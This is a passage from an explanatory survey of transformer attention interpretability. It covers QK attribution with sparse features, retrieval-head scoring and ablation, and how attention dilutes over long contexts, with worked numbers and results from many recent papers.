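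*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) contains nearly the same expansion. It separates the products $q_f \cdot k_g$, which come from the weights and are the same for every prompt, from the activations, which depend on the text.

Kamath and colleagues also tried a version of the prompt that mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". For the heads involved, two feature pairs contributed independently. "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" in the query matched the same feature in the key. The table gives a worked example with invented numbers, ignoring the leftovers. The two query features have vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0), the matching key features have vectors (2, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and $\sqrt d$ is 2.

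| Query feature (activation) | Key feature (activation) | Dot product | Term in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary (2) | token after Mary (1) | 4 | 4.0 |
| Mary (2) | aunt or uncle (2) | 0 | 0.0 |
| aunt or uncle (1) | token after Mary (1) | −1 | −0.5 |
| aunt or uncle (1) | aunt or uncle (2) | 2 | 2.0 |
| **Sum** | | | **5.5** |

The ordinary calculation gives the same result. The dot product of the full query, (4, 2, 1, 0), and the full key, (2, 2, −1, 0), is 11, and half of that is 5.5. But the table also shows that most of the score comes from "Sue" having followed an earlier "Mary".

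A model has many heads, so one also needs to know which of them carried the information in question. Two features that are many layers apart can be connected through an enormous number of chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, where each attention path runs through a single head. The share of head $h$ in the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$, its head loading, is

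$$z_s z_t\, \big(u_s W_V^h W_O^h \cdot u_t\big)\, a^h_{ts}$$

where $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are the head's value and output matrices and $a^h_{ts}$ is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. The loading is large if the head attended to that position and what it copied points towards the target feature. The drawback is that without transcoders the effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for that exact prompt.

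### Editing the features to test the explanation

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the scores of the important heads combined a general match for names with a specific match for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, but only in the keys of the heads with the highest loadings (between about 3% and 10% of all heads). The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

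This is much stronger evidence than the list of feature pairs. The edit did not change the values, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. So many heads had to be edited partly because of self-repair, in which later heads began attending to "Sally" when the edited ones stopped. Fewer than half as many edits produced the same effect when the attention patterns of all other heads were frozen.

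The features also explain how the "Sally" token received the information that "Aunt" came before it. Earlier heads had moved that information there, and their attention scores came mainly from a "first name" feature in the query and a "title preceding name" feature in the key. These features don't capture the distance between a name and a title. If a text mentions several people with titles, each name should match the title just before it, but these features match all the titles equally well.

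*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reaches a similar explanation by splitting the weight matrices into components instead of splitting the vectors into features. One head it examines is an induction head, which attends from a repeated token to whatever followed that token the first time. At the second "John" in a sentence, this head attended to "went", the word after the first "John". The components that contributed most were "names" in the query and "token followed a name" in the key, and editing them made the induction pattern disappear.

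Kamath and colleagues tested three other prompts on Claude 3.5 Haiku:

- **Opposites.** The model completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). When they suppressed "opposite" features in the query, it began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.
- **Multiple choice.** The question asks when the Second World War ended, and option B is 1945. The heads that fetched the letter matched "correct answer" features at option B. The researchers confirmed this by suppressing those features at B and adding them at A or C. They couldn't fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid much of the input.
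- **Checking a statement.** The model has to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

In the last case, Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. The same heads also seem to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, they responded to the difference of five between 18 and 23, again without clear evidence that the model had calculated the sum first.

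### The same heads on ordinary text

A head that appears to do one job on a chosen prompt may do other jobs on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing a single head's behaviour over a large body of text, and uses it to examine heads of the same model.

One of these heads matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The top feature pair is an "-ea" sound at the end of a line in the query and "newline after an 'ee' sound" in the key. The head copies the line break, which raises the probability that the line ends once the rhyme is complete. Luger and colleagues describe this as induction on sounds rather than words. They report no intervention on this head, so only attribution supports this explanation, unlike the one for "Aunt Sally".

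Another head, which earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line, does three unrelated things. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" before them. The feature pairs for the years suggested it would do the last of these for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986, so correctly explaining individual scores had not enabled them to predict the scores for other years.

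The multiple-choice head had the opposite problem. On ordinary text it also helps with sentiment classification and dialogue, and in each case it matches content marked as relevant with a query for that content. The features differ each time, but the head's key matrix maps several of the "relevant" features to nearly the same direction. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test.

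They explained one head most fully, a head that attends to things that don't belong together. Each of 185 sentences said that five cities were all in one country, but one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the country's own cities. The head's weights explain this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a cosine similarity of +0.17 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). The head's matrices reverse the sign, so a country's query has an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities, compared with 0.01 for other cities.

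The head's behaviour on real text was harder to understand. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently random "a", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution revealed a "Zambian" feature at that "a", which an earlier head had copied there from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27, which is higher than for Zambia but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries is only part of the explanation.

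### From a score to a weight

All of these explanations are about attention scores, but a token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. "Sue" scores 5.5, which gives it 88% of the weight if the only other token scores 3.5 and 12% if that token scores 7.5, even though the table for "Sue" is the same in both cases.

The largest term in such a table can even be irrelevant. Suppose a query feature interacts strongly with the constant part of the key. That adds the same amount to the score of every token, and the softmax cancels it (at least without RoPE, which makes the amount depend on distance). To explain why a head preferred token $j$ to token $m$, one has to compare their scores:

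$$\ln \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

This difference splits into feature pairs just as a single score does. That works well when there is one obvious rival, such as option A against option B, but a long text may contain thousands of rivals. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every token, including the negative ones, but they have to search by hand for those that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Luger and colleagues add that a head could attend to one token if it is present and otherwise to another, by giving the first a higher score. Looking at one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal this rule.

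RoPE complicates this further because the same two features can contribute differently to the attention score when they are 3 tokens apart than when they are 3,000 apart, and the residual stream doesn't contain this distance information. Kamath and colleagues think the method can be extended to handle this, but their case studies leave out the effect of position.

Reconstruction errors in the query and the key also compound, because the score is the product of the two. If the features reproduced each at 80% of its true length, the feature pairs would account for only 64% of the score.

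### Computations spread over several heads

QK attribution explains one head at a time, which may be the wrong unit. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes, using multitoken transcoders, which imitate a whole attention layer. Each feature has an encoder that reads from the source token, a decoder that writes to the destination, and its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. With every feature restricted to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features more often connected unrelated tokens.

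The notes treat this as significant evidence of attention superposition, in which one behaviour is spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues also suspect that this happens, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. The two positions are compatible because the experiment shows that mixtures of heads describe a layer more compactly, but does not identify a particular behaviour that is spread over several heads.

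Multitoken transcoders also take the attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain those patterns. Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features that would reproduce the patterns, but had trouble reproducing them accurately with few active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added.

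*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the attention layer with Lorsa, a layer of many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. The units have their own query and key matrices. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that draws attribution graphs with Lorsa units for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the feature pairs behind each unit's attention. Together, the graphs and feature pairs show what information moved and why, but only for the replacement layer, which may attend to the same token for a different reason than the original layer does.

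Other researchers look for structure directly in the queries and keys, without a trained dictionary. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* finds signals that causally affect attention by using the singular vectors of the combined query-key matrix, which are the directions to which a head's scores are most sensitive. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds query and key features without training.

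### How long an input these methods can handle

The case studies above mostly use prompts of a sentence or two, and the methods need far more computation on longer texts. Ameisen and colleagues found about a hundred active features per token, which would give 10,000 feature pairs for a single attention score. For one head attending from the last token of a 100,000-token text, that makes a billion pairs. Luger and colleagues leave long contexts, and heads that often attend over long distances, to future work.

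*S$^3$-Attention* (2026) uses sparse features in a system for long inputs. It trains an autoencoder on a model's keys and also applies it to the queries, so that keys and queries share a set of features. The system is designed to retrieve relevant text with limited memory, not to explain the model.

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) does without features so that it can handle longer inputs. Storing a single head's attention pattern over 100,000 tokens takes 20 gigabytes, and a model has hundreds of heads. The algorithm divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block, it narrows the earlier blocks down to the $k$ with the highest scores and discards the rest. It then looks for the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces two correct tokens in a row.

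The method could discard 97–99% of the links between tokens on reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and 90–96% in needle tests of up to 20,000 tokens. The paper's claim that the method scales to 100,000 tokens is based on how its time and memory use grow, as none of the experiments was that long.

Rosser and colleagues traced the route from the needle to the answer only at 1,000 tokens. The model found the needle with six blocks per query but not with three, so they looked at the links that were present with six and missing with three. These links suggested two routes, one through blocks in the middle of the text and one through the last few. The researchers make no causal claims about these routes, and their analysis leaves out the MLPs and the residual path. It also doesn't explain why one block scored higher than another, which QK attribution was designed to do.

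The pruning has its own position bias. Beyond about 8,000 tokens, strong pruning made the model miss needles near the end of the text. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to their fixed $k$, because a later block has more blocks before it and keeping the same number discards a larger share of them.

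## Which attention heads fetch information from far back?

For long documents, researchers mostly study which of a model's heads fetch information, a coarser question than why a head attended where it did. They usually find that a small share of the heads do, but which heads they identify depends a lot on how they define fetching.

### Induction heads

The best-understood of these heads is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues studied it at length in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

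Induction takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a text introduces "Marta Kovacs" and reaches "Marta" again ten pages later. At the position of "Kovacs", a head in an earlier layer has already stored the information that the previous word was "Marta". The induction head's query at the second "Marta" matches that information, so the head attends to "Kovacs" and copies it.

In this strict form, induction can continue a passage that the model has started to repeat, but it can't start the answer to a question. If the question is "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?", the last token before the answer is a question mark. The text that followed earlier question marks doesn't help, so some other head has to find the relevant sentence.

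### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, proposed a way to find such heads. They ran a needle test and watched every head while the model wrote its answer. A head gets credit for a token if two things happen at the same step: its largest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle, and the model generates that same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens for which head $h$ got credit, then

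$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for 9 of 10 needle tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and classified heads that averaged above 0.1 as retrieval heads. Only about 3–6% of heads qualified, and 45–73% scored exactly zero.

The same heads kept their role when developers trained a model further. Their retrieval scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in its long-context or chat version, so training on longer texts apparently extended the range of existing retrieval heads rather than creating new ones.

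To test whether the heads matter, the researchers switched off the highest-scoring ones and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Switching off 50 random heads did much less harm. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With a few retrieval heads off, the model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. With more off, the answer was to go to the beach, which is fluent but isn't in the text. On questions about recent news articles, removing retrieval heads lowered the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) by up to 23.1%, while removing random heads made no significant difference.

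This was good evidence that a few heads matter far more than most for copying out of a long text. But the definition is narrow enough that a head scores nothing for giving the right token its second-largest weight, even if it copies a lot from that token. Also, once the model has written "eat a", an ordinary induction head could supply "sandwich" and get the same score as the head that first found the sentence.

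### Heads that read one word and write another

Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced query-focused retrieval heads, which are the heads that send the most attention from realistic questions to the known evidence for each question. A head doesn't need to copy anything to qualify. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 of these heads per model, selected on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The same heads were also useful on quite different tasks.

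This still measures only where a head attends, not what it copies. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) therefore scores heads by what they write. Suppose the text states that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the model is asked who has been to Paris. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki" into the residual stream. This doesn't raise the head's retrieval score, because the token it attended to isn't the token the model generated.

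A model's last step compares the residual stream with a learned direction $u_y$ for each possible next token $y$. The result is the token's logit, its score before the softmax. Logit-contribution scoring takes what a head writes from position $j$ and measures how far it points towards the correct answer:

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\,\big(v_j W_O \cdot u_y\big)$$

It then adds up the contributions from the needle and subtracts what an average stretch of the same length contributes elsewhere:

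$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

where $n$ is the length of the needle and $N$ that of the whole text. In an illustrative example from Gema and colleagues, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7, and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. Twelve average tokens outside the needle therefore contribute 0.23, and the head's score is about 4.5. The subtraction keeps a head from scoring well just because it raises the answer's probability from everywhere.

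They tested the selection on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share little wording with the needle. They ablated each head by replacing its query with its average query, so that its attention could no longer vary with the query. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the correct answer and is 1 for a perfect match.

| 50 heads ablated, chosen by | ROUGE-L |
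|---|---|
| None ablated | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Retrieval score, measured on ordinary needle tests | 0.292 |
| Attention to the needle compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| Logit contribution | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, whatever the number of heads.

The fourth row is a control that uses the same subtraction but replaces $\phi_j$ with the plain attention weight. The control achieves about half of the improvement over the best older selection, so measuring what heads write adds only the other half. On Gemma-3-27B, the control beat the full method. Ablating its top 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the logit-contribution heads. The evidence for measuring what heads write is therefore good on some models and weak on others.

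The damage extended to tasks that were not used to choose the heads. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where the model has to track an object through a long story. For random heads, accuracy stayed within 0.05 of the baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. But on MuSiQue, accuracy fell further for the older retrieval heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

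"Non-literal" retrieval could still consist of several ordinary copying steps, with a match of meaning to find the right sentence. The model can't infer a name like Yuki from a famous tower, so the name must be in the text. If a head reads "Yuki" from the position of "Eiffel Tower", an earlier head may well have copied it there.

The two newer definitions select heads in different parts of the network. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the query-focused heads are in layers 17 to 20, and the ten heads with the highest logit contributions are in layers 29 to 34. This may be because middle layers find the evidence and later layers turn it into an answer. One could test this by ablating the middle heads and checking whether the later ones lose the information about the needle. Part of the gap comes from the logit contribution measure, which ignores anything that later layers do with a head's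 output and so tends to underrate early heads.

### A fixed set or a changing one

All these scores are averages over many tests, which makes a model's retrieval heads look like a fixed list. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead recorded which heads met the copying condition at each step. The needle was a random identifier that the model had to repeat exactly. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of 1,024 heads were active at an average step, but 238 were active at least once. Of the heads active at at least one of two consecutive steps, only 28% were active at both.

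Lin and colleagues then generated each token twice. For the second run, they switched off the heads that had been active in the first. This did far more damage than switching off the same average number of heads from the top of a fixed list. They conclude that other heads can't replace those active at a given step, and that the active heads aren't drawn in rotation from a somewhat larger fixed pool.

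Their own numbers suggest that they mostly are. As evidence against a pool, they report that the overlap between active heads and a fixed list gets smaller as the list gets longer. The overlap is a Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. With a list of 100 heads and 13 active ones, it can't exceed 13/100 even if every active head is on the list:

| Model | Active heads per step | Highest possible overlap with top 100 | Measured overlap |
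|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.97 | 0.130 | 0.124 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.69 | 0.097 | 0.096 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.202 | 0.180 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.20 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.061 | 0.061 |

The measured overlap is 89–99% of the maximum, so at a typical step nearly all active heads come from the same 100. Many other heads are active at some point, but only rarely. The index falls with longer lists because most heads on a long list are inactive at any one step.

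The earlier account holds up better than the title *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* suggests. Wu and colleagues had already found that only some retrieval heads, 12 in their long-context version of Llama 2 7B, were active in every test, and that weaker ones responded only to certain words. They counted a head as active in a test if it was active on at least one token of the needle, so even among those 12, the active heads may have changed from one token to the next.

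The ablation comparison also gives step-by-step selection an advantage, because this method switches off exactly the heads that were copying the token in question, after seeing which token it was. A fixed list of 13 heads will miss some of them at most steps. Small losses in accuracy also add up quickly, because only a perfect copy counts. If a model gets each of 20 tokens right with probability 0.9, it gets the whole string right only 12% of the time.

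Lin and colleagues also compared both kinds of selection in a system that uses five heads to pick out the relevant parts of the context. With Llama 3.1 8B, heads chosen step by step gave an F1 score of 0.559 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.510 for a fixed five. With Llama 3.2 3B the fixed five did better, 0.539 to 0.499, and in the other three models the difference was below 0.02. In practice, a fixed list seems to be a decent approximation.

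### Training against a model with its retrieval heads switched off

If retrieval heads do retrieve information, it should be possible to use them to improve a model. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) describes RetMask, a training method that generates two responses to each prompt, one from the intact model and one with the retrieval heads switched off, and then trains the model to prefer the first. The prompts are ordinary chat requests averaging 64 tokens, so any gain on long texts has to come from training on short ones.

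The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Source of the rejected responses | Average | Recall | Citing sources | Re-ranking passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 95.13 | 3.09 | 13.73 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 94.19 | 4.22 | 13.44 |
| 40 other heads switched off | 47.19 | 96.69 | 3.45 | 11.38 |
| 40 retrieval heads switched off | 48.68 | 95.44 | 5.25 | 18.16 |

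Half of the average gain also appears when the rejected responses come from a smaller model, so that half isn't specific to retrieval heads. The other half seems to depend on them, most clearly in re-ranking, where both controls made the model worse. Recall hardly changed, although it is the task most like the needle test that defines these heads. The model already scored above 95 on recall, which left little room for improvement.

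On Qwen3-8B, the gain at the same length was 0.89 points, and switching off random heads gave a slightly larger gain. Ma and Okazaki suggest that Qwen3 spreads retrieval over more heads, so the remaining heads compensate for those switched off and the two responses differ less. Across their four models, the gains were larger where a few heads held most of the retrieval score, but four models is a small sample for a correlation.

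They also remeasured the retrieval scores after training. In Llama 3.1, the 40 heads that had been off while the rejected responses were generated gained 0.051 on average, while all others gained 0.001. Training evidently changed the heads it was meant to change, but this doesn't show that the change caused the better results. Undoing the change in those heads alone could test that.

### Using retrieval heads as pointers

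DySCO, the method from Ye and colleagues, needs no training. Before generating each token, it runs the lower and middle layers of the model and averages the attention weights of the 16 query-focused heads, with some carry-over from earlier steps. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of that average, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens. Then it runs the whole model with $\ln \beta$ added to the attention scores of the selected tokens in every head, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. If the selected tokens had a total weight $s$ in some head, they now have

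$$s' = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s + 1 - s}$$

With $\beta = 2$, a share of 0.20 becomes 0.33.

In one test, the model has to follow a path through a long list of links between points. At 16,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19% to 33%. With 16 random heads in place of the query-focused ones, accuracy was 20%, so the gain depended on the choice of heads. Accuracy was 23% when the tokens were selected once at the start and kept, which makes sense because each step of the path needs a different link. The evidence is less clear on LongBench v2, a set of harder questions about realistic documents. At 64,000 tokens, DySCO raised accuracy on it from 43.4% to 51.2%, but random heads raised it to 47.0%, almost half of the gain.

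These results show that the heads' attention helps identify which tokens matter, and that the model does better when its other heads give those tokens more weight. The heads can attend to the right link even at steps where the model outputs the wrong one. The results don't show that the unmodified model depends on these 16 heads. DySCO is an external intervention that uses their attention to select tokens, and a separate search program that selected the same tokens might work as well.

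### What ablation can miss

Ablation can show that a model depends on a head, but self-repair may hide the dependence, because backup heads take over from the ones that are off. When Lin and colleagues switched off five or more active heads in Llama 3.1 8B, heads that had been idle began to copy the needle. At the step where most of these heads became active, between 4.5 and 7 of them were among the 20 strongest heads on the fixed list. They didn't fully replace the missing heads, since accuracy still fell to zero when 20 were off. But when a milder ablation leaves the answer intact, the reason may only be that backup heads took over.

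Removing 50 heads together avoids this problem but doesn't show which of them matter. If 10 are essential and 40 do nothing, performance collapses just as it would if all 50 were essential. Gema and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on patching single heads. The two top tens shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore claim only that the 50 heads are necessary as a group, not that each one is.

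The choice of control heads also matters in these ablations. Most heads in a model have a retrieval score near zero, and random heads may be less important for every task. Gema and colleagues tried to rule this out by ablating the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads that promote the answer using text outside the needle. This did not hurt performance. But their formula also gives a negative score to a head that attends to the needle and pushes the output away from the answer, and there is little reason to expect that removing such a head would hurt. A stricter comparison would ablate random heads from the same layers with equally large outputs.

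Finally, the ablated heads may also have had other functions. With their 50 heads ablated, Qwen3-8B and the other models still did about as well as before on simple sums and on facts from memory, such as which country a city belongs to. That rules out general damage to the network, but these prompts are short and need almost nothing from the context, so a model could have lost track of its instructions and still done well on them.

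Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that retrieval heads also fetch information from nearby text. They gave Mistral 7B exam questions and school maths problems, most of them short. Disabling the retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered directly, but it hurt performance a lot when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because the model overlooked information in the question it had just been given.

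## What happens when more tokens compete for the same attention?

A retrieval head can match the right token well and still read very little from it because of attention dilution. The attention weights sum to one, so every token added to the softmax reduces the weight on the others.

Suppose one relevant token scores $\Delta$ higher than $N-1$ distractors, which all have the same score. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the relevant token's term gives its weight:

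$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

Solving for $\Delta$ gives the gap that a head needs to reach a chosen weight $a$:

$$\Delta = \ln(N-1) + \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

| Tokens | Weight with a gap of 8 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 13.8 |

If the relevant token's attention score is 8 higher than every other token's, its term in the softmax is almost 3,000 times as large as any other, yet among a million tokens it gets only 0.3% of the weight. But the gap in scores needed for a fixed share of the weight grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, $N$. Each tenfold increase in $N$ adds about 2.3 to that gap, so going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles the gap needed for half the weight.

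Forde (2026), in *Topology Hub Optimal Transport*, gives the same formula for $R$ relevant tokens, whose combined weight is $R / (R + (N-R)e^{-\Delta})$. For a given $\Delta$, this weight depends only on the proportion of relevant tokens, so it stays the same if a text is ten times as long and repeats the fact ten times as often.

### Near misses and filler

Real distractors vary in how strongly they compete for attention. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) compares passages that resemble the relevant one with unrelated passages, in the 1–2% of heads that attend most to relevant text. A token from a similar passage adds about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as a token from an unrelated one. At that ratio, 3,000 tokens from similar passages add about as much as a million tokens from unrelated ones. If a tenth of the distractor tokens come from similar passages, they account for about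 97% of what all the distractors add to the denominator.

The first few near misses do the most damage. The ratio falls from close to 3,000 when they are rare to about 60 when they make up 90% of the distractors. The $N$ in the formula is therefore a poor proxy for text length, which helps explain why models can pass needle tests with very long but irrelevant filler.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes two ways that distractors can outweigh the relevant token. A single distractor can score higher than it, or many weaker ones can add up. Longer texts make both more likely. Suppose distractor scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the relevant token scores 8 above their average. With 1,000 distractors, the relevant token will almost always have the highest score, but with a million,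 about 30 distractors will score higher.

Multiplying all attention scores by a number greater than one sharpens the softmax, so the token with the highest score gets more of the weight. This helps when there are many weak distractors, but if a distractor already has the highest score, it gives that distractor even more weight.

### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution must eventually overcome any head that attends to the whole text. They call the effect dispersion. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a head, and let $\theta$ be the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. With $n$ tokens, every attention weight satisfies

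$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

If $\delta$ has a fixed upper limit, all the weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$. By the theorem, such a limit exists for any transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and a fixed temperature above zero. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many embeddings. Continuous layers map a closed, bounded set of vectors to another such set, and attention only averages vectors, so its output stays within the region they span. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text. RoPE doesn't change this, since rotating a vector preserves its length.

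The theorem doesn't specify how long the text has to be. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread $\delta$ in two of Google's Gemma models on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. The average over heads was 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one. With a spread of 5.7, no token out of 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the weight. But the head with the largest spread in the smaller model reached 14.8, which would in principle allow one token to keep half the weight among 2.6 million. The maximum in the larger model was 32.7, which would allow this for a text of any practical length. These are loose upper limits, because $\delta$ includes the lowest-scoring token, which may be far below the typical distractor.

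A trained model can avoid dilution at any practical length if it learns large enough gaps between attention scores, but it may not do so at lengths it never saw in training. In a small experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the temperature when the attention weights were too spread out raised the last two figures to only 57.7% and 14.0%. One likely reason is that sharpening the weights doesn't help when the wrong item scores highest by a clear margin. They got better results with Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning with the adjustable temperature improved performance on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting.

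A model can also avoid dilution by breaking one of the theorem's assumptions. If a head attends only to a fixed-size window, the number of competing tokens can't exceed the window's size. Attention that transforms each score independently, without a shared denominator, doesn't dilute either, but Veličković and colleagues warn that it makes ranking tokens harder.

Relevant text can also receive little attention because of an attention sink, a token that gets much of the weight regardless of its meaning. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, a model gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of a 4,096-token sample and most of the rest to a sink. A fine-tuning method designed to counter dilution raised the content's share to 41.4%. This result comes from one sample and measures only attention weights, but it shows that training can change the share a lot at a fixed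 length.

### One document among 10,000

The most detailed measurements of dilution in a language model come from BlockSearch, a version of Qwen3-0.6B that Gollapudi and colleagues trained to find documents in its input. Each document has a random four-digit code next to it, and the model answers a query by writing the code of the right document. The researchers trained it with 256 documents at a time and tested it with 500 to 10,000 (about a million tokens).

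The design separates the number of competing tokens from their distance to the query. Tokens in a document attend only to earlier tokens in the same document, while the query attends to all documents. Position numbers restart at each document, and the query always starts at position 300. Adding documents therefore creates no unfamiliar distances and doesn't change the keys of the other documents, apart from a small effect of the codes.

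The table gives results on MS MARCO. The accuracy columns show how often the first answer was right (Recall@1) over 400 queries. The search system is the conventional one built on the same Qwen3 model, and Gemini-3-flash is a Google model not trained for the task. The last two columns give medians over 100 queries at layer 19 of BlockSearch, where the model begins to settle on the first digit of its answer.

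| Documents | Search system | Gemini-3-flash | BlockSearch | Attention weight on right document | Right document's share of attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 0.823 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 75.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 0.478 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 52.8% | 52.0% | 43.8% | 0.102 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 38.5% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 0.018 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 20.2% | 16.2% | 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.01 |

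(The paper's text puts accuracy at 1,000 documents above 95%, but its own results table has 75.2%.)

To get the last column, Gollapudi and colleagues split the layer's attention output into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from everything else, then compared lengths. The right document's part fell from 43.0 to 0.2, while the whole output shrank by only 36%. The layer thus goes on writing to the residual stream at nearly the same strength, but what it writes comes from the wrong documents. The content of other documents grew from 28% to 87% of the output's length. (These shares don't add up to one, because the parts point in different directions.)

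The outputs for different queries also became more alike, with their median cosine similarity rising from 0.47 to 0.90. This suggests that the effects of many distractors added up, since the outputs should have stayed more distinct if a single rival document had dominated for each query. The model still gave 78 different codes for 100 queries, so it wasn't falling back on a default answer.

Gollapudi and colleagues repeated the analysis on SmolLM2, an open model with 360 million parameters. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to zero, and the right document's share of the output at the corresponding layer fell from 0.64 to 0.00. Both models show the same swap, but these vector measurements don't prove that it causes the wrong answers. Copying the layer-19 output from a run with 500 documents into a run with 10,000 would test that directly.

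### Why dilution isn't the whole account

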